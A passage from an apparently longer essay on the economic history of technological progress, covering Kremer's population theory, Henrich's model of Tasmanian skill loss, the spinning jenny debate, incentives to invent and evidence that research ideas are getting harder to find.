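Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row, in which productivity would take 350 years to double at the first positive rate and about 140 at the second. An economy that gets its energy from wood and animal feed needs land for both, and coal-burning steam engines removed that limit. This counts as a change in the structure of the economy in the last row and as productivity growth in the others, which is why the last row's rates are lower. A steam engine is a tool, so a forecaster of tools might reasonably count at least part of its effect as improvement, in which case 5% is too low.

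Other economists get different results. In Gregory Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow but steady growth in income per person from 1270 onwards. The date of 1600 is also only the most likely one. The simplest version gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

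Some technologies improved even when growth across the economy was zero. Printing spread through Europe after 1450 and made books far cheaper, and English pistols were already falling in price before 1600. But most people worked in farming, so these gains hardly affected total productivity. If an industry that accounts for 1% of output doubles its productivity in 50 years, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 1% at most, or 0.2% a decade. The growth estimate for the years before 1600 has a margin of error of plus or minus one percentage point a decade. The English evidence therefore rules out broad, rapid improvement before 1600, but not rapid improvement in a few trades.

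### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers an explanation for why progress was so slow for so long. Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it. If each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows to the limit set by technology. The percentage growth rate of the population should then be proportional to its size, which makes growth faster than exponential.

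World population roughly fits this pattern until 1950. In the estimates he uses, it was 170 million in the year 1 and grew by 0.04% a year over the next thousand years. In 1900 it was 1.8 billion, about 11 times as large, and it grew by 0.66% a year until 1950, about 15 times as fast.

The figures for early periods are partly guesswork, and few of them are independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose historical data economists use widely, relied heavily on one 1978 population atlas for everything before 1500. Estimates of world output are weaker still. Hanson (2000) describes how the economist Brad DeLong filled the gaps by assuming that the relation between population growth and income from 1850 to 1950 also held in earlier times. The resulting series therefore cannot be used to test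 whether it did.

Kremer also tested his argument on societies that had no contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated five inhabited regions: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Flinders Island was uninhabited, because its people had died out or left thousands of years earlier.

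The ranking rests on only five regions, and they differed in more than population. Eurasia, for example, had most of the large animals that people could domesticate. Tasmania also fits less well than the others. It probably had between 1,200 and 5,000 people, or 0.02 to 0.07 per square kilometre, so it may have been more densely populated than the Australian mainland. The case for ranking it below Australia therefore depends on its tools.

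Kremer's argument and the English estimates can be reconciled. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is compatible with their estimate of zero. At that rate, productivity would have risen by about 15% between 1250 and 1590. Data on wages and population cannot distinguish progress this slow from no progress at all.

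### Tasmania and the loss of techniques

People seem to have rarely lost their most basic techniques altogether. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* and found no gap long enough to suggest that toolmakers had forgotten how to work stone. The best-known case of loss, in Tasmania, involves more demanding skills. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than Aboriginal people on the mainland. Excavations show that they had once made bone tools and eaten fish, but had stopped both by roughly 3,500 years ago.

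In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmania's population had become too small to preserve its harder skills. His model works as follows:

1. Each person in a group of N has some level of skill at a task, such as making bone points.
2. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person.
3. Copying is imperfect, and the typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount L, which is larger for harder tasks.
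4. Results vary by an amount S, so a few learners get lucky or have a good idea and surpass the expert.
5. A larger group has more learners, and so a better chance that one of them surpasses the expert and becomes the next generation's model.

The average change in skill per generation is S × (ln N + 0.577) − L. Skill improves if this is positive and declines if it is negative, so there is a critical population size:

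N* = e^(L/S − 0.577)

If L is five times S for a simple skill, 83 people are enough to preserve it. If L is nine times S for a harder skill, it takes about 4,550. An isolated island of 4,000 people would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second, even though nobody had become less intelligent and everyone was still copying the best person available. The same people would have kept both skills while the island was joined to the mainland, because they could learn from experts there.

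Dwight Read, another anthropologist, objected in 2006 that the Tasmanian toolkit suited the Tasmanian environment. Hunter-gatherers tend to make elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation, as in the Arctic, and simpler ones where food is easier to get. On this view, Tasmanians gave up tools they did not need. Mainlanders may also have invented some of the supposedly lost technologies only after the sea had risen.

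In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized the theory more broadly. They argued that people in small societies learn mainly from parents and other relatives rather than from the most skilled person in the population. They also cited studies in which the size of hunter-gatherer populations did not predict the complexity of their tools.

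Henrich and colleagues replied the same year that population size still matters under other patterns of learning, as long as people can sometimes learn from someone more skilled. They added that the relevant number is how many people exchange ideas, which can differ greatly from the size of one ethnic group. Supporters also cite Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's 2010 study of fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. The societies ranged from Malekula, with about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, to Hawaii, with 275,000 people and 71 kinds.

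This reply makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since nobody can determine who exchanged ideas with whom 4,000 years ago. The Tasmanian evidence does not settle the question, because the archaeological record looks much the same whether people forgot how to make bone tools or stopped wanting them.

### Abandoned and forgotten techniques in large societies

Large societies have also given up techniques, sometimes for good reasons. Between late antiquity and the early Islamic period, wheeled transport largely disappeared from the Middle East and North Africa, which had used it for thousands of years. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), the historian Richard Bulliet explained that camels had become cheaper than carts. The Roman emperor Diocletian's price edict of 301 capped the charge at 20 denarii a mile for a 1,200-pound wagonload and eight for a 600-pound camel load. Two camels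 could therefore carry the same goods for 20% less, and they did not need roads. People in the region kept using wheels for pottery and raising water.

Medieval China lost a clockmaking technique that people still wanted. In the 1090s the official Su Song completed an astronomical clock in Kaifeng, the capital of the Song dynasty. A waterwheel drove it, and a mechanism released the wheel one step at a time. Invaders captured the city in 1127 and took the clock away. After the Song court re-established itself in the south, it failed to build another, even though Su had left an illustrated treatise. When Jesuit missionaries brought mechanical clocks from Europe more than four centuries later, Chinese officials received them as novelties.

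Such a loss is consistent with Henrich's model, even though China had around 100 million people in Su's time. Only a handful of them knew how to build the clock, and when few people practise a skill, the relevant population can be as small as a village's, even in the largest country in the world.

Roman concrete is a more famous example of lost knowledge, but popular accounts exaggerate it. The architect Vitruvius described the mixture of lime and volcanic ash in the first century BC, and his book survived, although builders in western Europe used the material much less after the empire collapsed. Samples from Roman harbours typically withstand less than half the pressure that ordinary modern structural concrete does. Roman concrete lasts partly because it contains no steel. Steel lets modern concrete span wide gaps, but it eventually rusts and cracks the concrete. Roman concrete also looks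 more durable than it was because people see only the buildings that are still standing.

Some details of Roman concrete had been forgotten. In 2023 Linda Seymour and colleagues reported that its lumps of lime, which researchers had often blamed on careless mixing, can dissolve and seal cracks. The material was ingenious, but modern engineers can build bridges and towers that the Romans could not.

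### Cardwell's law

Whole societies have stopped inventing as well. The historian Donald Cardwell observed in *Turning Points in Western Technology* (1972) that no nation had been very creative for more than a historically short period. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. The usual examples overlap with what the sociologist Jack Goldstone calls efflorescences, periods of growth that eventually faded. The efflorescences Bouscasse and colleagues list include ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age.

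Mokyr attributed the pattern to resistance from people who lose from new technology. A new machine reduces the value of existing skills and equipment, which gives the people who have them reason to oppose it. If they cannot compete in the market, they ask guilds or governments to restrict the machine. An inventive society creates more and more people with something to protect, and in time they become strong enough to block further inventions.

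This process can stop progress in one country without stopping it everywhere. In the seventeenth century, several German cities banned the ribbon loom, which let one weaver make many ribbons at once. Basel allowed it and became a centre of the ribbon trade. Mokyr thought Europe stayed inventive for so long because it consisted of many competing states, so a technique suppressed in one could move to another.

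The law is difficult to test because "historically short" has no definite length. It also rests on a few famous societies, which historians noticed because they had risen and then declined. Even if the law holds for every nation, technology as a whole can keep improving as long as there is another nation to take over.

### Which part of history should count?

The base rate of improvement depends heavily on the starting date. In Bouscasse and colleagues' data, 27 of the 62 decades from the 1250s to the 1860s belong to periods when average growth was positive, a base rate of 44%. Starting in 1600 raises it to 100%. If the count starts with the first stone tools, 3.3 million years ago, the last four centuries make up about 0.01% of the time covered.

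The argument for using a longer record is that a forecaster who starts in 1600 has picked the period because growth happened in it. Data from that period cannot show how often growth fails to start, and they show little about how it ends. They also include fewer independent cases than they seem to, because nails, lamps and computers all improved within one connected, industrialising world and are largely evidence of a single event. The longer record includes societies that developed separately, and several that grew for a time and then stopped.

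The argument for a short window is that conditions since 1600 resemble today's much more closely than earlier conditions do. For most of the stone-tool record, the toolmakers belonged to other species and may not have passed on techniques at all. How rarely *Homo erectus* improved the handaxe is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers will improve a machine over the next decade. Even England in 1400 had no printing presses, few literate people and about half as many inhabitants as a century before.

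One compromise, based on Kremer's argument, is to weight each year by the number of people alive. If ideas come from people, a century with a billion inhabitants offers far more chances for improvement than one with a million. In the population estimates he uses, the four centuries from 1600 to 2000 make up 0.04% of the past million years but roughly a quarter of all the years people lived in that time. With this weighting, the long standstill still counts for a lot, but much less than it does in calendar years.

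The right period of history to use also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Some efflorescences lasted several hundred years, so someone living in the middle of one would usually have been right to expect better tools ten years later, but often wrong to expect the society to stay inventive for another five centuries. The modern record is therefore the better starting point for a forecast of the next decade, while a forecast for the next millennium should give much more weight to the societies whose progress stopped.

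## What gives people reason to keep improving tools?

Societies that stopped inventing still had plenty left to invent, so part of the explanation may be that people had too little reason to try. Improving a tool takes time and money, and much of the effort fails. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 in the 1740s on a spinning machine that never succeeded (Allen 2007, *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*). That was at least a thousand times what a handloom weaver earned in a year. Economists have several theories about why people take such risks, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

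### The size of the market

The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that people invent mainly for profit, so they invent more where they expect to sell more. He found that sales and inventions rose together, and concluded that sales mostly drove invention. But invention could also drive sales, because better products attract more buyers.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. Different age groups use different drugs, and the number of 60-year-olds in a given year does not depend on how good the drugs for them are. For each category of drug, they worked out how much people of each age used it, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the potential market changed as the population aged and incomes rose. They then counted the new drugs that the US Food and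 Drug Administration approved in each category.

A 1% increase in the size of the potential market led to about 5% more new drugs, not counting generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired). Companies responded to the market they could expect five years later. This makes sense, because if a company develops a drug too early, a rival may produce a better one before the market has grown.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, 1% more sales should lead to roughly 1% more new drugs. At their estimated rate, a market that grew by 15% would get twice as many new drugs as before. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated that 1% more sales leads to only about 0.23% more new drugs. Acemoglu and Linn's model also implies that a large market does little to increase the number of new drugs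 where the science is hard and research rarely succeeds.

Governments can enlarge a market deliberately. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study by Amy Finkelstein of three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation that all American infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. Companies responded by starting more clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases those policies targeted.

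### Expensive labour and the spinning jenny

Prices can also influence what kind of improvement people look for. According to the theory of induced innovation, inventors try to save whatever is expensive. For example, between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold by the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more energy-efficient. Over the next decade, its cost barely changed while its efficiency rose a lot, a shift that Richard Newell and colleagues attributed to higher energy prices.

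The economic historian Robert Allen applies the theory to the whole Industrial Revolution. He argues that British labour was unusually expensive and British coal unusually cheap, so machines that replaced workers or burned coal paid for themselves in Britain before they did anywhere else. His main example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in the mid-1760s. It let one person spin many threads at once with a single hand-turned wheel, so it saved labour without using coal.

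Allen asks whether a woman who spun at home would have gained by buying a jenny with 24 spindles. He assumes that she spun for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that the jenny tripled her output per hour. She could then produce the same amount of yarn in a third of the time, which saved about 67 days' work. The annual return is the value of r that solves this equation over the jenny's ten-year life:

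price of jenny = sum over years t = 1 to 10 of (wages saved − maintenance) / (1 + r)^t

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 70 shillings | 140 livres |
| Spinner's pay for a full day | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Wages saved per year | 34.7 shillings | 30 livres |
| Maintenance per year | 7 shillings | 14 livres |
| Net saving per year | 27.7 shillings | 16 livres |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |

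Other investments returned about 15%, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. For India, where Allen had to estimate the price of a jenny indirectly, the return was −5.2%. Purchases fit these results. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. The French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it, so French spinners could have had them. Allen concludes that nobody outside Britain had a reason to invent the jenny, because nobody there would have used it.

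The result depends heavily on what a spinner did with the time she saved. Ugo Gragnolati and colleagues objected in 2011 that she might have kept working the same hours and sold more yarn. With Allen's other figures and the old rate of pay per pound, a French spinner who did this would have earned a return of more than 50% a year on her jenny. Allen replied that spinners probably aimed for a certain level of consumption and worked less once they reached it. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, find this hard to reconcile with how poor most spinners were.

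Humphries and Schneider's main objection to Allen concerns wages. For *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, they collected more than 2,500 records of spinners' pay and found that most spinners earned three or four pence a day. Allen had put a full day's pay in the mid-eighteenth century at eight pence. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), he replied that most of these women worked part-time. A woman who worked forty per cent of a full day would have earned 3.2 pence, so he thinks the records support his estimate.

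Daily pay matters less than it seems from this exchange, because the saving from a jenny depends on a spinner's earnings over the whole year. If she earned only 3.5 pence for a full day, the English return falls to 12% at 100 full days of spinning a year but rises to 59% at 250.

The timing is a bigger problem for Allen's argument. Manufacturers paid spinners by the pound, so they cared about the cost of a pound of yarn, not the time it took to spin. Humphries and Schneider find that the rate per pound, adjusted for the cost of living, fell slightly before 1770. In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (2013), Allen argued that a rise in women's wages around 1700 had made spinning machines much more profitable. Even if that is right, Hargreaves didn't build one until more than 60 years later.

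In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda compared the 41 counties of England and found that the textile industry grew where wages had been low. A county with wages 1% higher in the 1760s had about 6% less of its male workforce in textiles in 1831. The industry also grew more in counties with more skilled mechanics, but being near coal made no difference. They think coal mattered mainly as a source of heat for metalworking, which over centuries had trained the people who could build machines.

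Wages in a poor English county could still have been higher than wages in France, so this comparison doesn't directly refute Allen. But in *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2014) also argue that British workers were better fed and better trained than workers on the Continent, so they produced more for their higher pay. The agricultural writer Arthur Young, who supplied the daily wages in Allen's calculation, thought labour was generally "in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest". Kelly and colleagues add that many inventions of the period, such as gas lighting and the marine chronometer, were new products and did not obviously save labour.

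High wages probably help to explain who bought spinning jennies, but the case that they prompted the jenny's invention is much weaker. The air conditioner example is better evidence that prices influence what inventors work on.

### War between evenly matched rivals

Rulers have often paid for improvements that no market would have supported. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman explains why by treating war as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize, such as territory or glory, and the loser gets nothing. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their combined military effort.

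Rival rulers spend most on their armies when they are evenly matched. Suppose, for example, that two rulers are fighting over a prize worth 100 and can raise armies at the same cost. In equilibrium, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning and expects to gain 25. If one ruler has to pay three times as much for the same army, each spends 18.75, and the weaker ruler has a one in four chance of winning and expects to gain 6.25. If he must also pay a fixed 10 to maintain an army and a tax system, he will not fight, and the stronger ruler can win while spending little.

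This spending improves weapons because armies that use guns often find better ways to make and fire them. The losers copy what worked, so the rivals are roughly equal again and start the next war with better weapons. Hoffman thinks this cycle lasted so long in Western Europe because its rulers fought often and could easily raise taxes and copy each other. In Japan, the tournament ended when one ruling family unified the country around 1600.

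The theory is plausible but hard to test with so few cases. Eighteenth-century India also had frequent wars, and Hoffman has to explain its slower progress by arguing that Indian rulers found it harder to raise money.

Some of the spending also benefited civilian industry. According to Kelly and colleagues, the British navy's purchases of navigational instruments, huge iron anchors and cast-iron cannon supported a large class of metalworkers whose skills other industries could use.

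### Patents and prizes

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for a limited time, which is supposed to make inventing worthwhile. The economic historian Petra Moser tested how much inventors relied on patents by studying the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which list inventions whether or not they were patented. In *Innovation without Patents* (2012), she found that 89% of the British exhibits at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 had no patent. American inventors didn't patent much more often, although their patents were far cheaper.

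*How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005) compared countries with and without patent laws, using nearly 15,000 exhibits from the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876. Inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on a few industries, such as scientific instruments and food processing, where they could keep their methods secret. Inventions from countries with patent laws were spread across more industries. Exhibits are a rough measure of innovation, because the fairs included minor novelties along with major inventions. Even so, the evidence suggests that patent laws affected what people invented more than whether they invented.

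The jenny fits this pattern. Hargreaves patented it but could not enforce the patent because he had already sold some of the machines. Other people improved it without patenting their improvements. The first jennies had 12 spindles, and by 1780 someone had built one with 120. Samuel Crompton, who also took out no patent, combined the jenny with rollers to make the spinning mule, which dominated the nineteenth-century cotton industry.

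Prizes reward inventors without giving them a monopoly. Liam Brunt and colleagues studied a century of competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012). The society rotated many of its prizes between types of machine on a fixed schedule, so it was not simply picking types that were already improving quickly. The prizes attracted many more entries and seem to have led to better patents. Medals had more effect than money, perhaps because manufacturers could advertise their medals.

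### Learning through production

Some improvement comes as a by-product of making things. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general finding that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production is now known as Wright's law:

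cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Engineers call Wright's case an 80% learning curve because each doubling reduces cost to 80% of its previous level. This corresponds to b = 0.322. If the first aircraft takes 10,000 hours to build, the second takes 8,000, the fourth 6,400, the hundredth about 2,270 and the thousandth about 1,080.

Under Wright's law, how much cost falls each year depends on how fast production grows. A factory that builds 100 aircraft a year doubles its total in its second year, but the next doubling takes two more years and the one after that takes four. If cumulative production instead doubles every three years, and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by a steady 7.2% a year. Wright's law then gives the same result as a trend with a constant annual rate, so the two are hard to tell apart in forecasts.

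Wright's law describes a correlation between cumulative production and falling costs, and falling costs can also cause production to grow. There is some evidence that producers do learn from experience. At a steelworks in Horndal, Sweden, output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years although the owners made no new investment, as the economist Kenneth Arrow recounted in 1962. The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built ever faster during the Second World War, are a weaker example than they once seemed, because Peter Thompson showed in 2001 that much of the gain came from new equipment.

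### Why inventors keep so little of the value

Inventors usually receive far less than their inventions are worth to everyone else. Competitors copy the inventions, prices fall, and later inventors build on the ideas for free. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated how much innovators keep by checking how far business profits rose when productivity did. He found that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. By his estimate, they captured about 7% when an innovation was new and lost a fifth of their advantage each year. He treated nearly all productivity growth as innovation, including gains that nobody deliberately invested in, so innovators may keep a larger share of the value of planned research.

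The spinning jenny shows how large the gap can be between what an invention saves and what its inventor earns. Allen thinks it cost no more than £500 to develop. If each of the 20,070 jennies in Britain in 1788 saved as much as the small one in his calculation, together they saved about £28,000 a year, and Hargreaves, who invented the jenny, got almost none of that.

If innovators keep only a few per cent of the value they create, many worthwhile improvements will not attract investors. The record of improvement would be hard to explain unless people also had reasons other than profit to invent. Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europeans developed such reasons between 1500 and 1700. Scholars exchanged letters and books across borders and built reputations by publishing their findings. Many of them came to believe that knowledge should be useful and could improve people's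 lives without limit. Their sharing also gave craftsmen access to ideas they had not paid for.

Hargreaves fits this theory poorly. He was an illiterate weaver, his backer was a small farmer and cloth merchant, and the jenny required no science. Later machines fit better, because they needed precise metal parts and people who could make them. In 1799 the contents of one textile mill included £350 of "millwright's work", which supplied the power, and £950 of "clockmaker's work", the machinery itself. Mokyr (2021) credits these skills mainly to apprenticeship, in which masters taught methods that no book contained. Culture is much harder to measure than wages, and Europe's is a single case, so its contribution remains uncertain. But shared knowledge also makes the next invention easier, whatever the inventor's motive.

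### Reasons to leave tools as they are

A company that already leads its market has less to gain from a better product than a newcomer does. Suppose the leader earns £10 million a year from a machine, and a better one would earn £12 million. Developing the better machine would gain the leader £2 million a year, but a newcomer would gain the full £12 million. This is Arrow's replacement effect, and in Acemoglu and Linn's model the company with the best drug does no further research on it. In practice, a leader that expects a newcomer to succeed has much more than £2 million at stake, so the effect is strongest where the leader can keep others out.

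Guilds sometimes blocked new tools, as they did when German cities banned the ribbon loom. English guilds were mostly weak by the late seventeenth century, and Kelly and colleagues think this helped apprentices move into new trades.

Workers also had good reason to oppose machines. Humphries and Schneider cite an estimate that spinning employed more than a million women and children in Britain by 1750 and often provided over a third of a poor family's income. When Hargreaves's neighbours heard about his spinning jenny, they broke into his house and destroyed it. A mob later wrecked his jennies at a second site, and he moved to Nottingham. More riots followed as larger jennies spread. The protesters made invention more dangerous and expensive, but they could not stop it, because Hargreaves could set up in another town and other people could copy his design.

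Improving a tool can also become less worthwhile when people have enough of what it provides. Fouquet and Pearson estimated that in the late nineteenth century, a 1% fall in the price of light raised British consumption by as much as 1.7%. At that rate, halving the price would have increased total spending on light by about 60%, creating a larger market for further improvements. The response to price fell rapidly in the twentieth century. If a 1% fall in price raises consumption by only 0.5%, halving the price cuts total spending by 29%, so each improvement shrinks the market for the next.

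### Which incentives last?

The incentive to save labour fades unless the market grows. A machine that triples output per worker removes 67% of the original labour cost of each unit. A second tripling saves another 22% of the original cost, and a third only 7%. If sales also triple each time, each machine produces the same total saving. Rising wages can also restore some of the incentive, but by the mid-twentieth century nail makers had little labour left to save. Learning through production slows for a similar reason, because without growing sales each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. A prize for a specific machine stops being an incentive once somebody wins it.

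Competition gives people a more lasting reason to improve tools because it rewards being better than a rival, however good the tool already is. Hoffman's rulers have this incentive as long as they remain evenly matched. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the profit from the best drug depends on the size of the market and the size of the latest improvement, so a newcomer has as much to gain from the tenth improvement as from the first. Shared knowledge also lasts, since people can use it without using it up.

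The incentive to keep improving a tool depends largely on whether people find new uses for it as it gets cheaper. A carpenter who can buy nails for a tenth of the price doesn't need ten times as many. But cheaper computing made new uses affordable, so each advance created customers for the next. A forecaster can check for this by tracking total spending on a technology as its price falls. Rising spending suggests that the reward for further improvement is still growing, though it doesn't show how much more research each improvement will take.

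## Do improvements get harder to find?

A growing market pays for more research, but if each improvement also takes more work, the extra research may only keep progress at its old pace. The most influential attempt to measure this comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The four economists start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

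Research productivity is the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort over several decades by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Suppose a company's research spending rises from $10 million to $24 million while that wage rises from $50,000 to $60,000. Its effort has doubled, from the equivalent of 200 workers to 400. If its product improves by 5% a year in both periods, its research productivity has halved.

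Figures for a whole economy could mislead on their own. If the number of products doubled and each kept the same number of researchers, total research effort would double without any product improving faster, and research productivity would seem to have fallen. Bloom and colleagues therefore also look at single technologies.

### Chips, crops, drugs and the American economy

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, or 35% if compounded continuously. The pace hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. According to the paper's *Online Appendix* (2019), the effort figures combine the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies, and they count a company such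 as IBM only in proportion to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors.

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort grew much faster than yields for corn, soybeans and wheat. For cotton, research productivity fell if only work on better seeds counts as research, but rose slightly if work on protecting the crop from pests and weeds is included.

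Drug companies raised their research effort ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of that level by 2014. Counting drugs gives minor and major ones equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also compared research on particular diseases with the years of life it seems to have saved. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

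"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures improvement across the American economy by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23, but research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so total factor productivity growth has dropped by almost half.

Some of these falls are steep because the technology improved quickly, and others because each improvement made the next one much harder. To separate the two causes, Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly rate of improvement. The result, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as a technology advances. Each time the technology doubles, another 1% gain takes 2^β times as much effort as before.

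| Technology | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β | Effort for another 1% gain after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15× |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 4.6× |
| Corn yields, all research | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23× |
| Corn yields, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | About 7 | Over 100× |
| Cotton yields, all research | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | About −1 | 0.5× |
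| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 8.6× |

Measured by β, chips are among the mildest cases of ideas getting harder to find, though they are often cited as the clearest. Their research productivity fell fast because density doubled 21 times in 43 years, although each doubling made the next gain only about 15% harder. Corn yields, by comparison, did not double in the 40 years of data.

The estimates for chips barely depend on how effort is measured. College graduates may have become less exceptional as more people went to college, which would make their wage a poor basis for measuring research effort. When Bloom and colleagues tried two other wage measures, β stayed at 0.2 for chips and fell to about 2.5 for the economy. Some of the extra effort may also be duplicated, as when ten teams race to the same result. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives a β of about 2 for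 the economy if doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68%.

A more basic objection is that these results depend on measuring improvement in percentages. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors that engineers added to a chip each year grew about three million-fold, or more than 100,000-fold per unit of research effort. By this measure, chip research became vastly more productive. But anyone who extends an exponential trend is forecasting constant percentage growth, and a given percentage improvement has become harder to achieve.

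### When research effort stops growing

The growth equation behind these estimates is

g = αS / A^β

where g is the rate of improvement, S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. If g is to stay the same while A rises, S has to rise as fast as A^β, and A^β grows at β × g. For chips that is 0.2 × 35%, or 7% a year, which means doubling the effort every decade.

Research effort cannot grow faster than the workforce indefinitely. If one worker in a thousand does chip research, and the workforce grows by 1% a year while the number of chip researchers grows by 7%, every worker would be a chip researcher in about 115 years. The growth in research effort would slow long before then.

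Suppose it stops, and S stays constant. The equation then makes A^β rise by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, and the rate of improvement becomes

g(t) = g0 / (1 + βg0t)

where g0 is the rate at the moment effort stops growing and t is the number of years since then. For chips, with g0 = 35% and β = 0.2, the result is as follows.

| Years since effort stopped growing | Rate per year | Time to double | Total gain | Total gain at a steady 35% |
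|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2 years | 1× | 1× |
| 10 | 21% | 3.4 years | 14× | 33× |
| 20 | 15% | 4.8 years | 80× | 1,100× |
| 50 | 8% | 8.9 years | 1,800× | 40 million× |

If effort stopped growing, chips would improve more slowly but never stop improving. After 50 years, they would still be improving faster than lighting did in its best half-century. A forecast that chips would keep getting better would be right throughout, but a thousandfold gain predicted within 20 years would take about 43.

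For the economy as a whole, with β = 3 and initial growth of 1.5% a year, the growth rate falls to 0.8% after 20 years. It takes 22 years to halve, compared with 14 for chips. Progress in chips slows sooner despite their low β because they improve so much more each year.

If effort keeps growing but more slowly, the rate of improvement settles at the growth rate of effort divided by β. If effort grew by 2% a year, the rate of improvement would be 10% a year for chips and less than 1% for the economy. All of this assumes that further improvement is physically possible, which may not be true for a single technology.

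### The great stagnation

Economists were arguing about a slowdown before Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen argued that Americans had picked the "low-hanging fruit" by settling free land, educating clever children who would once have gone without schooling, and exploiting the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

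Robert Gordon made the longer historical case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Between 1870 and 1970, electric light, running water, cars, telephones and antibiotics transformed daily life, and much of that transformation could happen only once. Gordon estimated that American total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to 1% a year from 1994 to 2004, largely because of computers and the internet, then fell to 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. He expected innovation to continue at roughly its pace since 1970.

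Mokyr, who believes that Europe's culture of shared knowledge kept it inventive, has been Gordon's most persistent critic. He accepts that the easiest discoveries have been made but argues that science keeps producing tools that put harder ones within reach. The telescope and the microscope opened up fields that nobody could have studied before, and he expects fast computers, gene sequencing and lasers to do the same. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the difficulty of research follows a smooth curve, but a weaker reason to expect faster growth, because researchers' instruments were improving throughout the period in which Bloom and colleagues found their productivity falling.

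Mokyr also argues that official statistics miss much of the benefit of new goods, as Nordhaus found with light. But statisticians missed a great deal before 1970 too, so mismeasurement explains a slowdown only if it has grown worse. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson calculated that annual American output would have been about $3 trillion higher without the slowdown after 2004. Estimates of the internet's unmeasured benefits were far smaller. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, whether or not they used much information technology.

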